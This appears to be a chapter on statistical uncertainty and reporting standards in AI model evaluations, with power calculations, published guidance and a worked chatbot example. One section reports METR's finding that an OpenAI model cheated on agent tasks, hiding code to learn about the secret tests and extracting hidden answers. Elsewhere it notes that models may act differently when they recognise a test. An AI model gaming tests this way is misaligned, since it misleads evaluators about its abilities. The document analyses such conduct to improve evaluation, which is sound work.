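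Whether more items help depends on how the judges disagree. If one judge is stricter than the others on everything, the score will be off by the same amount however many items there are. But if the judges are equally strict overall and disagree only about particular replies, their differences tend to cancel as the number of items grows. Messing's 44 percent comes from this second kind of disagreement. This explains why doubling the number of items was projected to cut variance by 39 percent, the most of any single change in that experiment. The paper nevertheless stresses the variance that more items cannot remove. Using one judge instead of three would have roughly doubled the variance.

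Ordinary intervals still did badly, with 80 percent coverage in the safety experiment compared with 93 percent when Messing included the other sources of variation. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the ordinary standard error was 57 percent too small. The individual shares are less certain, because three judges are very few for estimating how much judges vary and because the 44 percent share became 87 percent when Messing used a model based on log-odds instead of probabilities.

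Messing found that repeated trials on MMLU were almost worthless, while Wang recommends them. Both can be right, because repetition helps in proportion to the variance within items, which is probably small for a multiple-choice question and large for a long chain of reasoning. Wang also compared pairs of models, where differences in difficulty between items partly cancel, so the variance within items makes up more of the total.

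Variation between prompts counts as error only in some evaluations. A company whose product always uses the same instructions wants the score for those instructions, just as a company with a fixed set of checks wants benchmark accuracy. The wider interval, which includes variation between prompts, is for claims about how the model performs when other people use it.

### Choosing the number of items and trials

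A power analysis calculates in advance how large a difference an evaluation can detect. By convention, evaluators accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. This requires δ to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Since 2.80² is about 7.85, the formula for paired comparisons gives the number of items:

n = 7.85 × [Var(p_A − p_B) + (E[p_A(1 − p_A)] + E[p_B(1 − p_B)])/K] / δ²

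Systems A and B differ by 5 points on every item. To detect this difference with one trial per item, an evaluator would need 903 items. With five trials per item, 181 are enough, so the existing 200 are sufficient. If B's advantage varied between items with a standard deviation of 10 points, the evaluator would need six trials of each of the 200 items. If the standard deviation were 30 points, the evaluator would need at least 283 items, even with unlimited trials of each.

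Miller derived this formula correctly but made an arithmetic error in illustrating it. The first example compares two models whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between them takes 969 items, even with no variance within items. This calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between items, but the assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, so 727 items are enough. In a second example with 198 items, going from one trial to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 points, rather than from 13.2 to 7.5 as Miller reports.

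For a single score, the best number of trials depends on what items and trials cost. If new items cost nothing, each trial should use a new one. If they are expensive, the lowest standard error for a given budget comes from

K = √[(cost of an item / cost of a trial) × E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p)]

Suppose a new item costs $50 to write and a trial costs $2. For the two-level example, K is √(25 × 0.15/0.09), or about 6. A budget of $10,000 pays for 161 items with six trials each and gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the wider population. With the same budget, the standard error would be 3.5 points with one trial per item and 3.1 points with 25.

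Six trials are far too few to estimate the success rate on a particular item, as a company would want to do before giving an agent one task to repeat thousands of times. For a rate near 50 percent, the standard error is about 20 percentage points with six trials, and reducing it to 5 takes 100 trials.

The variances in these formulas have to come from earlier data. For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used ten randomly chosen public submissions to predict how much the spread of scores would increase if 40 tasks were concentrated in a few projects. When the tasks came from two or more projects, the predictions were within 3 percent of the typical result for 119 other submissions. Taking 20 tasks from each of two projects gave about the same precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. Individual submissions, however, differed considerably from the typical one. Old data can also be misleading when a new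 system is much better. If the success rate has risen from 60 to 98 percent, the variance of a single result has fallen from 0.24 to 0.02, and an evaluation planned with the old figure will use about twelve times as many items as necessary.

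## What an evaluation report should state

An evaluation report should state how many items and trials a score comes from, how the evaluator chose the items, and which settings the model ran with. Readers can't judge how far off the score might be without this information, and most published scores don't include even the settings.

### What evaluators publish now

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, they checked whether the record included the settings needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, they required only the temperature and the maximum length of the reply. Of the 50,461 combinations, 96.5 percent lacked at least one required setting. The temperature was missing from 93.9 percent and the maximum length from 95.6 percent.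 For tests of agents, they also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on each run, and no record had either.

Developers seemed to report their settings less completely than outsiders did. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported, the outsiders' records contained 16.6 percent of the required settings on average and the developers' contained none. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers collected the results. They took many from leaderboards and from files that evaluation software produces, so a temperature that a developer gave only in the appendix of a long document could count as missing. The developers' figure of exactly zero makes this more likely. But anyone who compares models on a leaderboard still lacks the missing settings, whoever left them out.

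Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2 percent of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the 5 percent threshold ignores sampling variation, which could explain some of the differences. Suppose two evaluators each run the 200-item example once, with the same items and settings. Each score has a standard error of 2.7 points for those items, so the difference between them has a standard error of 3.9 points. The two scores will differ by more than 5 points about one time in five by chance.

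Passing the check would not make a result repeatable, because the check does not require a report to state the seed, the hardware or whether the software ran in a deterministic mode. For an ordinary benchmark, it does not require the number of trials either.

### What official guidance asks for

In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to run several trials of each item, allow for variation at temperature zero, and report a standard error or an interval. They should record the model version, settings, prompts, scoring method and exact version of the test code, and keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs. They should also name the provider, because companies that host the same model can serve versions with different abilities. If a model's output includes a remark that it is being tested, the report should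 mention this and discuss how it might affect the results.

The guidance covers automated tests of what a model can do. It does not cover the interpretation of results, tests of how a model tends to behave, or tests of agents. The Network says that many of the same practices apply to agents, and refers readers to the work of Rabanser and colleagues. The guidance is therefore least helpful for questions such as how often an agent will break a rule.

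NIST is preparing voluntary guidance on similar tests. It released a first draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. In November, NIST invited comments on a separate draft about uplift, which is how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

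The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI is a third source of requirements. According to the Network, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the evaluator meant to test rather than a flaw in the test, and external validity means that the result also holds in real use. Reproducibility is harder to apply to a system that samples its answers. Two evaluators who each run ten trials of the 200 items will almost never get the same 2,000 results, but their success rates will usually be within 2.4 points of each other if only chance separates them. So 60 and 62 percent would agree, while 60 and 64 percent would suggest that something differed between the tests. Readers need an interval to judge whether the second test reproduced the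 first.

### Reliability as an objective in itself

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by the group that proposed the twelve measures of agent reliability, argues that evaluations should aim to measure reliability as well as ability. It points out that NIST's own framework for managing AI risk already treats being "valid and reliable" as the basis of trustworthy AI. The framework defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, which an average score does not measure.

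According to the Princeton group, the NIST draft separates the variation between a model's attempts from the variation between items, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items. But it presents the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The group wants repeated trials to be a basic requirement because they show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time, which a developer can investigate, or different ones each time. The group also asks evaluators to report the other dimensions of reliability, and the worst outcomes as well as the average.

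This is a good reason to repeat runs, although the group's five runs per task measure an agent's overall consistency better than its reliability on any one task.

The group also asks evaluators to say what kind of use a result supports. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to work alone.

Neither the Network nor the Princeton group asks evaluators to give an upper limit on the rate of harmful behaviours that never occurred in a test, or to explain what further information or control over the system would have made its next outcome easier to predict. Both omissions matter to anyone deciding whether to use the system.

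### When the scoring rule matters more than the interval

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, published an unusually open account of a result it did not trust, its measurement of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, its draft submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

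| How METR counts a run with cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three figures come from the same runs, but the last is at least 24 times the first and far above the upper end of the first interval. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40" would not know that scoring the same behaviour another way gives over 270 hours.

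An evaluator cannot decide how to score cheating by running more tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, fails 40 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 60 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the evaluator discards those runs. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. With 10,000 tasks the margins would shrink to about 1 point, but the evaluator would still have to choose between 40, 50 and 60 percent.

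A change in scoring rule that moderately raises an agent's success rate can greatly lengthen its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. Suppose the success rate falls by 5 percentage points each time task length doubles. If a different scoring rule raises the success rate by 20 points at every length, the time horizon doubles four times, making it 16 times as long.

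The right rule depends on what the reader wants to know. For a customer who needs the work done honestly, a run with cheating is a failure. For someone assessing the risks of a very capable model, it is closer to a missing result, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. In that case, 11.3 and 270 hours give a rough range for its ability. METR found that discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, which is why the upper limit reached 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Under any rule, cheating that METR failed to detect would still count as success.

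METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond its competitors and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which appeared two weeks later, also places the model below the lower "High" threshold.

An evaluator should choose the main scoring rule before seeing the results, as METR did, and report how many runs were in dispute and what the result would be under other reasonable rules. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post, and that this requirement did not change its conclusions. Readers need to know about such arrangements to judge how independent a test was.

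### An entry for one result

The table shows what a report could state about the system in the 200-item example after ten trials of each item. Suppose the system is a chatbot that answers customers' questions for an online shop. It succeeds in 90 percent of trials on half the questions and in 30 percent on the other half, but the evaluator does not know this.

| Part of the entry | What the evaluator writes |
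|---|---|
| System and testers | The model version, the provider and the dates of the test. The shop paid for the test but could not change the report. |
| Held fixed | The instructions, the tools, a temperature of 1, the maximum length of a reply and the scoring rule |
| Varied | The seed, which was new for each trial, and the size of the batch, which only the provider could control |
| Items | 200 questions, drawn at random from last year's customer messages, with ten trials each |
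| Success rate | 60 percent, plus or minus 1.7 points for these questions and 4.5 points for similar ones |
| Single outcomes | Two attempts at the same question had different results 30 percent of the time |
| Consistency | Five correct answers out of five on 30 percent of questions |
| Disputed scores | Staff disagreed about 40 replies, which count as wrong. Counting them as right would give 62 percent. |
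| Events that never occurred | No reply revealed another customer's data. The 95 percent upper limit is 0.15 percent of replies for these questions and 1.5 percent for similar ones. |
| Untested conditions | Languages other than English, customers who try to trick the chatbot, other wordings of the shop's instructions, and later versions of the model |

The margin is 1.7 points for benchmark accuracy and 4.5 points for generalized accuracy. Counting the disputed replies as right moves the score by 2 points, which is more than the smaller margin.

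More trials would narrow both margins, but two attempts at the same question would still disagree 30 percent of the time. The consistency row also shows 30 percent, but that figure is pass^5, the chance that five attempts at the same question all succeed.

Even a perfect record over ten trials is weak evidence that the chatbot answers a particular question reliably. It will answer about 35 of the easier questions correctly in all ten trials, even though it has a one in ten chance of getting each of them wrong every time it answers. If a shop let the chatbot handle those 35 questions unsupervised because of that record, the shop would soon see mistakes.

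The upper limits for events that never occurred differ by a factor of ten because repeating a question ten times can provide less information than asking ten different questions. If the chatbot were equally likely to reveal data in reply to any question, all 2,000 clean trials would count, and the rule of three would give 3/2,000, or 0.15 percent. But it might reveal data only in reply to certain questions, and do so every time. If 1.5 percent of customers' questions were like that, a random set of 200 would contain none of them about 5 percent of the time, and repeating the questions in that set would not expose the problem. Since the evaluator can't tell which case is true, the safe limit for similar questions is 3/200, or 1.5 percent. For a million such questions, that would allow up to 15,000 leaks. To lower this limit, the evaluator has to test more questions.

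The last row needs no calculation but may be the most important. If the shop starts serving customers in Welsh, none of the figures in the rows above will apply to those customers.

### Saying what did not reduce the uncertainty

An evaluator who calls the remaining unpredictability "irreducible" is claiming that nothing could reduce it, but has only tried a few things. It is more accurate to write "not reduced by" and name what the evaluator tried. Readers can check that claim and see which steps nobody has taken.

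| Common wording | More precise wording |
|---|---|
| "The remaining uncertainty is irreducible." | "Further trials did not reduce the disagreement between attempts at the same question. The testers had no access to the seeds." |
| "The model is non-deterministic." | "With the same settings, two attempts at a question disagreed 30 percent of the time. The testers did not try other temperatures." |
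| "The model does not reveal private data." | "No reply revealed private data in 2,000 trials, which did not include attempts to trick the model." |
| "The customer received a wrong answer because of random variation." | "The model gets this question wrong in about seven of ten attempts." |

A step that seems to have no effect may have a small one that the test could not detect. In the shop's test, the 30 percent disagreement rate has a margin of error of about 2 points. If a lower temperature reduced the rate to 28 percent, a second test of the same size could easily miss the change. The evaluator should therefore give the rates before and after the step, with their margins of error, instead of writing only that the step did not help.

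The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), an international standard, similarly sorts the components of an uncertainty by how they were estimated. A Type A estimate comes from statistical analysis of repeated measurements, and a Type B estimate comes from anything else, such as a manufacturer's specification or expert judgement. The guide states that the two types do not differ in nature, so a scientist can combine them without first deciding which uncertainties are due to chance.

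The guide also encourages scientists to list every source of uncertainty in a budget. For the chatbot's score on similar questions, the choice of questions contributes a standard error of 2.1 points and luck in the trials contributes 0.9. Suppose the evaluator also knows from tests of similar chatbots that rewording the instructions moves the score by a standard deviation of 2 points. That would be a Type B estimate. If the sources are independent, their squares add up:

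√(2.1² + 0.9² + 2.0²) = 3.0 points

If the shop wants a claim that covers other reasonable wordings, the 95 percent margin is about 6 points instead of 4.5. Luck in the trials accounts for only 8 percent of the total variance, so running more trials would narrow the margin much less than testing more questions or several wordings.

An uncertainty budget can include only effects whose size someone can estimate. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) tells scientists to correct their results for known biases, but nobody knows the right correction for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The report therefore has to describe that possibility in words, among the untested conditions.

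The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) separates the likelihood of an outcome from its confidence in a finding, which it rates from very low to very high according to the evidence and how far that evidence agrees. An evaluator could write that the chatbot answers 60 percent of questions correctly, with high confidence for last year's questions but low confidence for questions about a new product range. The evaluator would then not need to widen the interval around the 60 percent to cover a doubt that nobody can quantify.

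For rare harms, numerical probabilities alone are better than the IPCC's words for likelihood. The IPCC uses "exceptionally unlikely" for any probability of at most 1 percent, so the term covers both a leak in 1 percent of replies and a leak in one reply in a billion. In a million replies, the first rate would produce about 10,000 leaks and the second would probably produce none. In experiments that David Budescu and colleagues published in 2009, people also took the IPCC's terms to mean less extreme probabilities than the IPCC intended, and printing the numbers beside the words reduced the problem.

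### Objections to fuller reporting

At $2 a trial, running the shop's test ten times costs $4,000 instead of $400, and a trial of an agent on a long task may cost far more. The Network accepts that outside evaluators often have small budgets and considers it an open question what they should do first.

Most of the entry costs almost nothing to produce. An evaluator who runs each question once already knows the settings, the scoring rule, the disputed replies and the untested conditions, and can calculate a margin of error of 6.8 points for similar questions. A second trial of each question adds $400 and shows that attempts disagree about 30 percent of the time, give or take 6 points. Only the row on consistency needs at least five trials per question. Extra trials don't change the safe limit on leaks from similar questions, which is 1.5 percent after either one or ten trials of each question.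 When money is short, two trials per question and a complete list of settings are a reasonable minimum.

A second objection is that more numbers can create false precision. Readers may take a margin of 1.7 points as a sign that the evaluator knows the chatbot well, even if next month's customers will ask different things. This danger is real, and a warning in the last row of a long table does not remove it. Putting the limits in the same sentence as the number helps, as in "60 percent of last year's questions in English". When the doubt about conditions or scoring is much larger than the margin of error, the evaluator should say that there is no reliable figure. METR did this and still published its three estimates, so readers could see why.

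Many readers want a single number. In interviews with Reuel and colleagues, officials and other policy specialists said that people in their field have little time to piece together technical details, so the researchers built two views of the same records. One shows the settings in full, and the other explains in plain language what a benchmark measures, what its main weakness is and who should use it. An evaluation report could likewise begin with one sentence and follow it with the complete entry.

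Which number belongs in that sentence depends on the decision. If staff check every reply before it goes out, the shop can use the 60 percent success rate to estimate how much work the chatbot will save. If the chatbot answers customers directly, the shop should also be told that it would answer only 30 percent of questions correctly five times in a row. Even a simple pass mark can require more than one number. Suppose the shop wants to be confident that the success rate is at least 58 percent. The chatbot passes on the tested questions, where the interval is 58.3 to 61.7 percent, but not on similar questions, where the interval is 55.5 to 64.5 percent. A reader who sees only "60 percent" can't tell that the decision depends on which questions the shop has in mind.

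The last objection is that when a report says nobody could have predicted a wrong answer, the developer could claim that nobody was responsible for it. But people may still be able to prevent a failure they can't predict. The shop cannot know which of the customers who ask one of the harder questions will receive a wrong answer, but it can expect seven in ten of them to. It could pass those questions to a person, and the developer could train the model to answer them better. If the success rate on such a question rose from 30 to 100 percent, the mistakes would stop and the outcome would become predictable, even if nobody knew the random seeds.

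Repeated trials make it harder for a developer to excuse failures as bad luck. That excuse is plausible after a single failure, but if a model fails seven out of ten attempts at the same question, the developer has to explain why the model was allowed to answer it. Even when failures are rare, a company that knows their rate can foresee roughly how many there will be.
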